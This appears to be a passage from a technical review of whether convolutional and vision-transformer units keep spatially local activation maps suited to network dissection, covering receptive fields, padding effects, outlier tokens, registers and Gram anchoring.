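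The inequality comes from counting paths. In one dimension, two layers of filters three positions wide connect five pixels to each output. The middle pixel can reach the output by three routes, its neighbours by two and the outermost pixels by one. With three layers, the numbers of routes are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. As layers accumulate, the pattern approaches a bell curve, and for $n$ layers of filters of width $k$ with equal weights its standard deviation is

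$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

The effective receptive field covers a smaller share of the theoretical one as depth increases, because it grows with the square root of the depth while the theoretical field grows linearly. Twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide. The effective field, measured as two standard deviations on either side of the centre, is 15 pixels wide, or 36% of the theoretical width. With eighty layers, the widths are 161 and 29 pixels, and the share falls to 18%.

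Trained networks do not have equal weights, and the proof covers their non-linear functions only under simplifying assumptions, so Luo and colleagues also measured two trained ResNets. One labelled the pixels of street scenes and had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards, or about 7% of the theoretical area. The other classified images of 32 × 32 pixels. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, but its effective field did not fill the images. The effective field grew during training in both networks, so training can partly undo the advantage of central pixels if this improves performance on the task.

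*Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017), a paper on object detection, gives VGG-16 an effective receptive field about 104 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical 196. (It calls the layer pool5, but 196 is the figure for conv5_3.) A 104-pixel field covers about 22% of the area of a 224-pixel-square image and spans more than six cells of the feature map, so the layer is only loosely local.

Dissection uses single units at their most active, so a derivative averaged over many inputs is not quite what it needs. The method in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) is closer. The paper estimated each unit's receptive field by covering squares of 11 × 11 pixels at many places in an image. The measured fields were much smaller than the theoretical ones, especially in later layers.

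Two other studies support this. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed images from only the central 5 × 5 cells of AlexNet's layers, and in some cases the recovered area was much smaller than the theoretical receptive field. Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, found that convolutional features can locate things at a much finer scale than their receptive fields.

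Convolutional layers therefore supply usable maps, but for late layers we know this only from measuring trained networks, because convolution alone does not guarantee it. If conv5_3 has to be measured, there seems to be little reason not to test other layers with a grid in the same way.

### What the borders give away

The equivariance rule fails near the edge of the image. VGG-16 surrounds the input of every convolutional layer with a ring of zeros, called padding, so that the grid keeps its size. The receptive field of a corner cell in conv5_3 begins 90 pixels outside the image and ends 106 pixels inside it, so about 71% of its area is outside the image. The zeros mark where the image ends, and later layers can pass this information inwards.

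Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether position can be read from a trained classifier's features. They froze the classifier and trained one small convolutional layer on its features to produce the same left-to-right ramp for every image, so the content of the image was no help. They scored the output by its rank correlation with the ramp, where 1 is perfect. The small layer scored 0.01 when given raw pixels, 0.74 when given features from VGG-16, and 0.93 when given features from ResNet-152. On a black image, the layers trained on VGG-16 and ResNet-152 features scored 0.75 and 0.99, respectively.

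Position was easier to read from deep layers than from shallow ones, with scores rising from 0.10 in VGG-16's first block to 0.66 in its fifth. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16, the combined score fell from 0.74 to 0.38, though some of that fall may be general damage, because the network kept weights it had learned with padding. Padding the small layer alone also added position information, raising its score on raw pixels to 0.27 with one ring of zeros and to 0.40 with two. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), a follow-up, likewise reports that a network encodes more position information with two rings than with one.

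Dissection can mistake a unit that responds to position for one that detects a concept, a problem that has received little attention. A unit that responded to the top of the picture, whatever was there, would overlap with many "sky" labels, so its IoU would be well above chance. Shuffling the locations within its maps would lower the score just as it does for a real sky unit. A better control would pair each concept mask with the unit's map from a different image. The score of the "top of the picture" unit would hardly change, while that of a real sky unit should drop.

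### Fully connected layers

VGG-16's first fully connected layer, fc6, takes the last pooled maps as input, which have 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels. Each of its 4,096 units has 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 weights and outputs one value per image, so the layer's output has no spatial grid and the question of locality does not apply to it.

The layer's design does not record which positions are neighbours. If the 49 positions are reordered in any way and the weights are reordered to match, the unit's value stays the same for every image, because the weighted sum contains the same terms in a different order.

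A fully connected layer can still encode spatial information. Each input position has its own weights, so a unit can respond to a wheel at the lower left and ignore the same wheel at the upper right. This makes it better suited to encoding absolute position than a convolutional unit, which applies the same weights everywhere and can distinguish the two locations only through the effects of padding.

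Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, tested what information about an image each layer of AlexNet preserves. For each layer, they trained a second network to reconstruct the image from that layer's values with the least squared error. By that measure, the best reconstruction is the average of all natural images that could have produced those values. If a layer retained nothing about an object's position, the reconstruction would blur the object across all the places it might have been.

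The reconstructions became clearly worse between the last convolutional layer and fc6, where the error roughly doubled. They still showed the right colours and the approximate positions of objects, even when the second network received only the 1,000 class scores of the final layer. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) changed the training objective to reduce the blur, and also found rich information about the image in AlexNet's deep layers and class probabilities.

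Mahendran and Vedaldi's results seem to conflict with this. They started from random noise and adjusted it until AlexNet's values for it matched those for a given photograph. When they matched only the values in the last layers, a photograph of a flamingo produced an image of several flamingos or parts of flamingos at different positions and sizes. Dosovitskiy and Brox described position as "completely lost" in these reconstructions.

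Mahendran and Vedaldi looked for any image that fits a layer's values, and found that images with objects in the wrong places can fit. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead estimated the average of the natural images that fit, and found that it shows objects in about the right places. So the values don't determine the layout, but they are good evidence of it.

The second network also learns what photographs usually look like, so it may supply part of the layout itself, for example by putting sky at the top. When Dosovitskiy and Brox gave it features computed from grey images, it often coloured the sky and grass correctly, although those features contain no colour. But what photographs usually look like doesn't determine whether an apple is on the left or the right, so at least some of the recovered layout must come from the layer. A fully connected layer keeps a good deal of layout, but spreads it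 over thousands of units and loses the grid that would let anyone read it from a single unit.

### A single value as a constant map

One could still run the original algorithm on a fully connected unit by copying its value to every pixel. With 60,000 images, the top 0.5% of values then comes from the 300 images that activate the unit most. The mask covers those images completely and the others not at all. If each image has $N$ pixels, the score becomes

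$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\text{active}} |L_c(x)|}{\sum_{\text{active}} N + \sum_{\text{inactive}} |L_c(x)|}$$

This is not a problem for scenes, because their labels also cover whole images. A scene category in Broden has 38 images on average. If kitchens had that many, a unit whose 300 images included all of them would score at least 38/300 ≈ 0.13, well over the cut-off of 0.04.

For objects, the score measures whether the unit picks the right images and how much of those images the object fills. It can't exceed the average share of the active images that the object fills. The table covers an object that appears in 491 images, the average for Broden, and a unit whose 300 active images all contain that object. It compares the unit's score with the best score that any mask of the same total area could achieve, assuming that all the active images have object labels.

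| Object's share of each image that contains it | Score with a constant map | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A unit with no spatial information can thus reach more than half of the highest possible score, and can pass as a "detector" if the object is fairly large. An IoU above 0.04 therefore does not prove that a unit localises anything. This is also a reason not to use constant maps to name objects. A kitchen unit would have the same mask whether the candidate was "cabinet", "stove" or "floor", so its name would depend mostly on which of these takes up the most room in kitchens and is rare elsewhere.

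### Running fc6 as a convolution

A fully connected layer can also produce a real grid of values, with no change to its weights, if it is applied as a convolution to a larger image. The 25,088 weights of an fc6 unit form a filter 7 positions high, 7 wide and 512 channels deep. A 224-pixel image gives this layer a 7 × 7 input, so the filter fits in only one position and produces one value. A 448-pixel image gives it a 14 × 14 input, so the filter fits in 14 − 7 + 1 = 8 positions in each direction and produces an 8 × 8 map. The two later fully connected layers become 1 × 1 filters applied at each position of this map.

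This conversion was standard practice before anyone dissected a network. Simonyan and Zisserman converted VGG-16's three fully connected layers in this way to test the network on whole photographs of different sizes, then averaged the resulting maps of class scores. Whether fc6 has a grid therefore depends on the size of the image, not on the layer's weights.

The converted map is coarse, with cells 32 pixels apart. Each cell corresponds to a window of 224 × 224 pixels, a quarter of the enlarged image's area, and neighbouring windows overlap by 86%. Bau and colleagues place each value at the centre of its receptive field, and here all 64 centres lie within the middle half of the image's width and height. The outer 112 pixels on each side contain no centres, so the program would have to fill them by extending the nearest values.

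Enlarging the photograph also doubles the width of every object, so a unit that responded to a whole bus may now have only half a bus in its window. The values are not exactly those the original network would give if it processed each window separately, although Long and colleagues call the two equivalent. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that a separate window has a border of zeros, while a window inside a larger image has the neighbouring parts of the picture around it. This surrounding picture widens the receptive field of a converted fc6 unit to 404 pixels.

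Converted layers were still useful for finding objects, despite their coarseness. Long and colleagues trained a converted VGG-16 further to label pixels, and it reached a mean IoU of 56.0% on the validation images of a standard benchmark. The best earlier system had scored 52.6%, though on the benchmark's separate test images. Long and colleagues still found the output too coarse, so they added connections from earlier layers to sharpen it. Their result shows that a fully connected layer can be turned into one that localises. It doesn't show that an ordinary classifier's fc6 units have good maps, because their network had learned from pixel labels. Dissecting the converted units of a VGG-16 without this further training would be an easy way to test that.

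### Vision transformers, judged by their structure

The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues begins by applying the same linear map to every 16 × 16 pixel patch, which is equivalent to a convolution with 16 × 16 filters and a stride of 16. The result is a 14 × 14 grid of tokens with perfect locality, since each token depends only on its own patch. In ViT-Base, this step need not lose information, because a patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers and so does its token.

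The hidden units of the feed-forward layers keep the grid of tokens and do not mix information between positions. Any loss of locality comes from attention, which draws on all tokens, so after a single attention layer every value can depend on every pixel. In a convolutional network, distant pixels have few paths to a given value, whereas attention has no built-in bias toward nearby positions.

Without position embeddings, attention doesn't take into account where patches are, so shuffling them would produce the same output vectors in the shuffled order. Attention is then equivariant to every rearrangement of the patches, not just to shifts, which again shows that equivariance doesn't guarantee locality. Attention adds to a token's old vector instead of replacing it, which favours the token's own patch. Whether this is enough to preserve spatial information depends on the learned weights.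 In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that even the lowest attention layers combine nearby and distant patches, though tokens still depend strongly on their own patch.

Like a channel at the end of ResNet-152, a feed-forward unit in a vision transformer has a grid of values, each of which can depend on the whole image. There is more reason to expect locality in the convolutional network, but neither architecture guarantees it.

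Unlike the other tokens, the class token belongs to no patch, so a unit's value on it has no place on the grid and is comparable to the output of a fully connected unit. Each feed-forward unit has 197 values per image, one for the class token and 196 that form a map. If the network makes its prediction from the class token, the map can be misleading in the last block. No attention layer follows that block's feed-forward layer, so a unit there affects the prediction only through its value on the class token, which the map leaves out.

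### Windowed attention, mixers and pooled outputs

Swin, a transformer that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, partly restores the guarantee. It starts from patches of 4 × 4 pixels and allows attention only within windows of 7 × 7 tokens, so in the first block a token can depend on at most 28 × 28 pixels. The second block shifts the windows so that they straddle the old boundaries, which raises the limit to 56 × 56. These fields are not centred on their tokens, because a token in the corner of a window can attend only to tokens on one side of it. Swin also merges neighbouring tokens between stages, and by the last stage a 224-pixel image is reduced to 7 × 7 tokens. One window then covers the whole grid, so the guarantee no longer holds.

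MLP-Mixer, a Google design from the same year, has neither attention nor ordinary convolutions after its patch step. It alternates between two small fully connected networks. One processes the channels of a single patch at a time, so each of its hidden units has a grid of values, like the feed-forward units of a vision transformer. The other processes a single channel at a time and combines its values from all patches. Its hidden units have one value for each channel rather than for each position, so they have no grid, even though the layers directly before and after them do. Whether such a design preserves spatial information therefore depends on the layer.

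Global average pooling removes the grid more thoroughly than a fully connected layer does. It gives all positions the same weight, so shuffling them doesn't change the output, even if the weights aren't adjusted to match. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that information about absolute position remains after pooling, encoded in the pattern across channels. This can happen when padding has made some channels more active near particular borders. The missing grid hardly matters for dissection, since each pooled unit is the average of one channel, whose map is available just before pooling.

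The table sets out what each type of layer offers. "Open" means that the structure alone does not decide the matter.

| Layer | Grid | Locality | Recoverable layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early convolutional layer | yes | guaranteed by a small receptive field | yes |
| VGG-16, conv5_3 | 14 × 14 | loose; field of 196 pixels, about 104 effective | yes, with less detail |
| ResNet-152, last convolutional layer | 7 × 7 | likely, but not guaranteed | open |
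| Fully connected layer | no | does not apply | colours and rough positions |
| fc6 as a convolution, 448-pixel image | 8 × 8 | coarse; windows of 224 pixels | open |
| Global average pooling | no | does not apply | some absolute position |
| ViT patch embedding | 14 × 14 | guaranteed; 16 pixels | yes |
| ViT feed-forward units, patch tokens | 14 × 14 | not guaranteed | open |
| ViT class token | no | does not apply | open |
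| Swin, first two blocks | 56 × 56 | guaranteed; at most 56 pixels | open |
| Swin, last stage | 7 × 7 | not guaranteed | open |
| MLP-Mixer, units that mix channels | yes | not guaranteed | open |
| MLP-Mixer, units that mix patches | no | does not apply | open |

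## Whether patch tokens stay tied to their image patches

Only measurements on trained networks can show whether the values of a vision transformer's units reflect the patches at their positions. Several teams have measured this since 2021 and mostly found more locality than the architecture requires. They also found that locality fails in the last block of some networks, in a small number of odd tokens in many others, and late in some very long training runs.

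### Which patch a token resembles

Raghu and colleagues compared vision transformers of several sizes with ResNets, most of them trained on JFT-300M, a very large Google image dataset. They took the token at one grid position in the final block and measured which input patch it resembled most. The values in a token and a patch of pixels can't be compared directly, so they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of vectors using the similarities between vectors within each set.

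Suppose $m$ images go through the network. For the chosen token, let $K$ be the $m \times m$ table of dot products between the token's vectors for every pair of images. Let $L$ be the same kind of table for the pixels of one input patch. After subtracting the row and column means to get $K'$ and $L'$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\langle K', L' \rangle}{\lVert K' \rVert\, \lVert L' \rVert}$$

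where $\langle K', L' \rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The score is 1 if the pairs of images that are alike in the token are also alike in the patch, to the same degree, and near 0 if the two tables are unrelated. Repeating the calculation for every patch gives a heat map over the image. The team averaged 20 runs with 10,240 images each.

In the transformers, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, even in the final block. Tokens at the edge also resembled patches elsewhere along the edge. Positions in the ResNet's final layer were much less distinct, with similar scores over a broad area. Its earlier layers were more distinct, but still less so than the transformers. By this measure, the transformers are better localised than the ResNet, even though people restrict dissection to convolutional layers.

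This result is weaker evidence about the fourth premise than it first appears, because CKA measures only part of what dissection needs. Applying the same rotation to all the token vectors leaves every dot product in $K$ unchanged, so the CKA score stays the same. Yet in Bau and colleagues' experiment, a random rotation reduced the number of unique concepts in AlexNet by 80%. CKA describes the token as a whole, so it doesn't show whether any single unit has a usable map. A low score doesn't rule out dissection either, since the best unit on Bau and colleagues' project page came from a ResNet.

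Part of the difference comes from how the network makes its prediction. Raghu and colleagues trained a vision transformer that used global average pooling, as a ResNet does, instead of a class token, and its final tokens resembled their own patches much less clearly.

They confirmed this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a frozen network's values. Each probe was trained on ten ImageNet images per class and predicted an image's class from a single token. In a ViT-B/32 with a class token, probes on patch tokens did poorly right up to the last block. In the pooled transformer and in ResNet-50, probes did well in late layers. A single token of the pooled transformer ended up about as useful as the average of all of them, so its late tokens seem to hold much the same description of the whole image. This makes it more doubtful that late tokens in a pooled transformer stay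 tied to their patches.

### Why global attention doesn't erase locality

Raghu and colleagues also calculated the mean distance between a token and the tokens it draws on, weighted by attention. They did this for each attention head (one of the several averages that a block computes in parallel) over 5,000 images. The lowest blocks had both local and global heads, but in the highest blocks all heads were global.

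Training data also mattered. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 didn't develop local heads in their lowest blocks when trained on ImageNet alone, and were much less accurate. The smaller ViT-B/32 developed them either way.

Tokens in late layers still stay tied to their patches because attention adds to a token instead of replacing it. The team measured effective receptive fields with the same kind of derivative that Luo and colleagues used on convolutional networks, averaged over all channels and 32 images. The fields became global about halfway through the transformer, but the token's own patch still stood out. In the attention layers' output, measured before it was added to the token, the patch lost most of its prominence in later blocks, while in the feed-forward layers' output it remained prominent.

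To measure how much each layer changes a token, they divided the length of the vector that passes through unchanged by the length of what the layer adds, $\lVert z \rVert / \lVert f(z) \rVert$. This ratio was high for the class token and lower for patch tokens in the first half of the network, and the reverse in the second half. Patch tokens therefore change mostly in the first half, and the class token mostly in the second.

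Hidden feed-forward units are better candidates for dissection than the raw output of a late attention layer, even though both have a grid of the same size. A hidden feed-forward unit takes its input from the token after the attention output has been added to it, so the unit can inherit the token's tie to its patch.

### Maps of single units

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) studied single units directly in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* Their main network was a ViT-B/16 with 12 blocks, and they looked mostly at the hidden units of its feed-forward layers. For each unit, they used gradient steps to generate an image that activates it strongly, found the real images that activate it most, and mapped its activations onto the grid of patches.

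In block 5, for example, one unit's generated image looked like gravel, and its most activating photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road. The unit was active on almost all the rocky patches and inactive on the lizard. The activation maps of other units, including units in deep blocks, also roughly segmented the image. Results were less clear for keys, queries and values, the vectors from which attention computes its weights and averages. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that these vectors encode too many concepts in 768 numbers.

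Attractive examples could be unrepresentative, so the team also ran a masking test. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and called a patch active if the unit's value there exceeded 0.5. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and counted how many patches were still active. If each value depends on its own patch, blacking out 30% of the active patches should switch off about 30% of them. The count fell linearly in every block except the last.

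The count is stronger evidence than the sum of the unit's values, which the team also plotted. If a unit had the average of all the local evidence at every position, hiding 30% of that evidence would lower every value by 30%, so the sum would fall linearly in that case too. The count would instead stay high until the common value dropped below 0.5, then collapse. An even better test would be to check whether the values fall at the blacked-out positions and hold steady elsewhere.

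This is the most direct evidence so far against the fourth premise. It comes from individual units and depends on where the evidence lies in the image. It isn't a full dissection, since the team didn't compare the maps with concept masks or report how many units had good maps.

### The dispute over the last block

The maps were different in the last block, where a unit that responded to shopping carts, for example, was active almost evenly over the whole image. Ghiasi and colleagues concluded that this block mixes all tokens and acts like a learned form of average pooling.

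They supported this with two experiments on ImageNet classification. In one, they kept the class token out of the first 11 blocks, so that patch tokens could exchange information only with one another, and then inserted a class token with the same value for every image before block 12. In the other, they left the network unchanged but applied its final classifier, which had been trained on the class token, to one patch token at a time.

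| Test | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| Class token isolated until the last block | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| Classifier reads one patch token, average over positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| Classifier reads one patch token, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

The isolation result shows that the class token can collect nearly everything it needs in a single block. It doesn't show that the patch tokens have lost their locality, because a class token could also collect local evidence from all over the image. The single-patch result is stronger evidence that they have, because a classifier that wasn't trained on patch tokens gives the right class three times out of four from one token at an arbitrary place, often on the background.

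Ghiasi and colleagues say that this contrasts starkly with Raghu and colleagues, who found final tokens well localised. Some of the conflict disappears once one considers what the measures can detect. Suppose the token at position $i$ is $t_i = g + \varepsilon p_i$, where $g$ describes the whole image and is the same for all tokens, $p_i$ describes the patch, and $\varepsilon$ is small. If $g$ and $p_i$ vary independently, then comparing the token with patch $j$ gives approximately

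$$\langle K', L'_j \rangle \approx \langle K'_g, L'_j \rangle + \varepsilon^2 \langle K'_{p_i}, L'_j \rangle$$

If the first term is about equal for all patches, the second term still puts the peak at $j = i$. The heat map can therefore peak in the right place even when the token is mostly global, and a classifier that reads $g$ will succeed at any position.

This doesn't explain another result from Raghu and colleagues, whose probes did badly at reading the class from single patch tokens. The probes had only ten images per class, but the same kind of probe worked well on the class token. If patch tokens held the class in the same form as the class token, as they evidently did for Ghiasi and colleagues, ten images should have been enough. So the two networks probably differed in this respect. Raghu and colleagues used a ViT-B/32 trained on JFT-300M, while Ghiasi and colleagues used a publicly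 released ViT-B/16 for ImageNet, and neither team ran its test on the other's network.

Later data suggest that networks differ in this respect. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained ImageNet classifiers on single output tokens from several networks. Of these, DeiT3 had been trained on class labels, OpenCLIP on image-caption pairs, and DINOv2 on images alone.

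| Network | Class token | One ordinary patch token | Patch as share of class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-M | 81.1% | 69.2% | 85% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.8% | 59.2% | 78% |
| DINOv2-S | 74.8% | 55.6% | 74% |
| DINOv2-G | 81.6% | 50.0% | 61% |

The share for Ghiasi and colleagues' network is 90%, closest to that of DeiT3-M, which was also trained on ImageNet's labels. Training on the same labels that the test uses may therefore spread information about the image's class to every token. This is only a guess, because the networks also differ in size and data, and the shares depend on how the classifier is trained. Running both CKA and the single-patch test on one network would take little compute and would be more informative than further argument.

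The answer matters little for dissection. In a network that predicts from its class token, the last block's maps are the least useful anyway, because they leave out the value at the class token, which is the only one the prediction uses, so block 11 is a better choice.

### Outlier tokens

The next problem affects only a few tokens, but it also occurs in middle and late blocks. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright spots in the attention maps of several transformers, often on empty background. In DINOv2-g, which has 40 blocks and 1.1 billion parameters, they traced the spots to tokens with an unusually large norm (vector length). Most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, but a separate group, 2.37% of the total, had norms above 150.

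These outlier tokens appeared on patches that looked much like their neighbours, such as patches of uniform background, and more often near the image borders. They stood out from about block 15 onwards, and they emerged only after a third of training. Only the three largest of six DINOv2 model sizes had them.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to recover different kinds of information from a single token.

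| Recovered from one token | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Its position, exactly right | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Its position, average error in distance | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Pixels of its patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The outlier tokens hold less information about their own patch than other tokens do, and more about the whole image. The difference is large for aircraft but modest for ImageNet, and Darcet and colleagues don't explain why. They think the network finds patches with redundant content and reuses their tokens to store global information.

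An outlier share of 2.37% is large for dissection, because the original threshold keeps only the top 0.5% of a unit's values. There are almost five outlier tokens for every place in the mask. If a unit had its highest values on about a fifth of the outliers, they could fill its mask. The mask would then mark patches whose tokens hold little information about that part of the image.

The proposed remedy was to add registers, extra tokens with no image position, which take over the role of global storage. Darcet and colleagues retrained three kinds of network with four registers each, and the outliers among the patch tokens disappeared. To test whether the remaining tokens were good for finding things, they used LOST, a method that locates objects from the similarities between patch features, without any labels. Its score is the percentage of images in which it correctly locates an object.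 The results for the VOC 2007 photographs were mixed:

| Network | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 |

OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers, although they removed its outliers too. For this network, LOST used the attention layer's value vectors, which had no visible artifacts even without registers. The outliers were visible in the keys and queries. The effect of outliers on a map therefore depends on both the network and the part of the layer the map comes from.

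According to the paper's appendix, a probe recovered the positions of ordinary tokens 66.3% of the time in a DINOv2 model without registers and 65.8% of the time in one with them. The errors in reconstructing pixels were also nearly identical, at 15.9 and 16.0. Registers therefore remove the outlier tokens without noticeably improving the ordinary ones. Someone dissecting an older network can probably leave out the outliers and keep the remaining 97 or 98% of the map.

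### The units that create them

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that the outlier tokens' large norms in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 appeared right after the feed-forward layer of block 6. Fewer than ten hidden units in that layer were consistently very active on the outlier tokens and near zero almost everywhere else. The team called these units register neurons and detected them by averaging each unit's activation at outlier positions over many images.

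They then tested whether these units cause the outliers. During a forward pass, they copied each unit's highest value to a patch they chose and set its other values to zero. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and by choosing several patches they could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random units had little effect.

One can also move the outliers out of the image. Jiang and colleagues added an empty token to the input of a trained network and sent the outliers there. In DINOv2-L, this raised the LOST score on VOC 2007 from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP's score again hardly changed, rising from 30.8 to 30.9. Anyone with access to a network's activations can use this method, since it requires no retraining.

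Another experiment confirms that an outlier token loses its local content. CLIP networks can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it, and this happened in 50.5% of a set of about 1,000 such pictures. When the team moved outliers onto the patches with the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%).

Register neurons can mislead dissection because they can look like good concept detectors. Their maps are sharp and sparse, and the active patches lie on uniform background, so a program might name such a unit "sky" or "wall". Shuffling the unit's map or pairing it with a different image's labels would lower the score, as it would for a real sky unit. Removing the units would also seem to confirm that they matter, since setting them to zero lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. But these neurons create outliers, a role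 unrelated to sky. Jiang and colleagues point out that no method that correlates activity with image content can discover such a role. Finding it requires comparing the unit's map with the token norms.

One extra token may not be enough for every network. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports two sources of outliers in SigLIP2, a network trained on images and text, and applies the test-time remedy repeatedly to reduce them.

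### Which findings hold for other transformers

Darcet and colleagues based most of their analysis on DINOv2-g. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the analysis on DINOv2-g and then on other networks, including Swin and PVT, two transformers whose grids shrink from stage to stage. They largely confirmed the original results for DINOv2-g, but several of those results didn't hold for the other networks.

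| Claim | DINOv2-g | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens | holds | fails for DINOv2-L, where some spots have ordinary norms |
| Outliers come with large size | holds | small DeiT3, OpenCLIP, Swin and PVT models have them too; DINO and DINOv2-B don't |
| Outliers lie on redundant patches | holds | holds for DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B; barely for Swin-S; not for PVT-b2 |
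| Outliers hold global instead of local information | holds | mostly holds for DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B; not for Swin-S or PVT-b2 |
| Registers remove the spots and don't reduce accuracy | holds | confirmed only within the DINOv2 family |

The first row shows why judging a network by its attention maps, which are popular because they are easy to draw, can mislead. The maps show where the class token gets its information, and they can be spotty even when the patch tokens themselves are fine.

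The position probes in this study also give some information about ordinary tokens. Raw accuracies aren't comparable across the networks because their grids differ in size. A fairer measure is how much the probe improves on always guessing the centre of the image.

| Network | Average error, ordinary tokens | Error when guessing the centre | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 0.67 | 14.15 | 95% |
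| DINOv2-S | 1.07 | 14.15 | 92% |
| PVT-b2 | 1.21 | 2.65 | 54% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 3.87 | 5.35 | 28% |
| DeiT3-M | 4.29 | 5.35 | 20% |
| Swin-S | 2.67 | 3.04 | 12% |

The probe can recover a token's position almost fully at the end of DINOv2, but it does barely better than chance in DeiT3-M and Swin-S. The latter two may still have useful maps, because a token can lose its position information and still encode what its patch shows, which is all dissection needs. The probes also used final output tokens, where Ghiasi and colleagues found the mixing. Still, anyone who wants to dissect the last layers of these networks should check them first.

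Some of the results for outlier tokens are odd. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe found their exact position slightly more often than that of ordinary tokens (8.2% against 6.8%), although its average error for outliers was worse than if it had always guessed the centre. In PVT-b2, it found their exact position 100% of the time. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to PVT's convolutions, which keep neighbouring positions in order. A simpler explanation is that the outliers always appear in the same few places, which would make their positions easy to learn. The paper's feature maps do show them concentrated in small regions.

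### Large models and long training

Registers don't always keep patch features from getting worse during training. *DINOv3* (2025) describes training a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters and four registers. The model's patch features got worse even though its patch norms stayed stable throughout, so it didn't have the outliers that Darcet and colleagues described.

During training, the DINOv3 paper tracked how well its models classified ImageNet images from the class token and how well they segmented VOC photographs with a linear layer on the patch tokens. Classification kept improving, but segmentation peaked at around 200,000 training steps and then declined in both the 7B model and the smaller ViT-g. In the 7B model, it fell below its early level. Heat maps of the similarity between one patch and all the others were smooth and well localised at 200,000 steps, but by 600,000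 steps many irrelevant patches had become similar to the chosen patch. Over the same period, patch tokens grew more similar to the class token.

The team's remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network as a reference. If $X_S$ holds the current patch vectors of an image, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ those of the earlier version, training adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

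This keeps the similarities between patches close to what they were but lets the vectors change in other ways. The team switched it on after a million steps, and segmentation improved significantly within 10,000 more. An early reference, from step 100,000 or 200,000, worked well, but one from step 1,000,000 did harm.

Like CKA, this penalty doesn't change if all patch vectors are rotated in the same way. It can restore the locality of whole tokens, which single units depend on, but it doesn't favour units that are easy to name. DINOv3's clean similarity maps therefore don't show that its units are interpretable.

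Model size alone doesn't predict whether patch tokens stay tied to their image patches. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined iBOT, a training objective used in DINOv2 and DINOv3 in which the network predicts features of hidden patches. They trained transformers of four sizes on ImageNet with and without iBOT, keeping the other settings the same within each size, and applied two tests that need no labels.

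One test measures how well a linear model can recover colours, edges and textures from a patch token. The other cuts a piece out of an image, enlarges it, and checks whether its tokens match tokens from the region it was cut from. When the piece covers a tenth of the image, a random match lands in that region about 10% of the time.

In the two smaller sizes, iBOT lowered matching accuracy in the last block by 11.8 and 16.9 percentage points but hardly affected the recovery of colours and textures. In the two larger sizes, it raised matching accuracy by 3.3 and 4.0 points and made colours and textures harder to recover. A token can therefore keep its patch's appearance while becoming harder to distinguish from tokens elsewhere, or lose some of that appearance while becoming easier to distinguish. Dissection depends more on whether tokens can be distinguished by location, since a unit that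 detects dogs doesn't need to retain the colour of their fur.

These results cast doubt on an explanation by Baxevanakis and colleagues, who credit iBOT for DINOv2's strong position and pixel scores. In the controlled comparison, iBOT weakened matching in small models and pixel recovery in large ones. The tests aren't identical and DINOv2 had far more training data, so the explanation could still be partly right.

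Weng and colleagues also tried Gram anchoring. In ViT-B/16 it raised matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%, and to 40.8% when the reference was a network trained without iBOT. In ViT-L/16 neither version helped consistently, and the one with the iBOT-free reference lowered matching accuracy. Gram anchoring worked for DINOv3, but it may not work for other networks.

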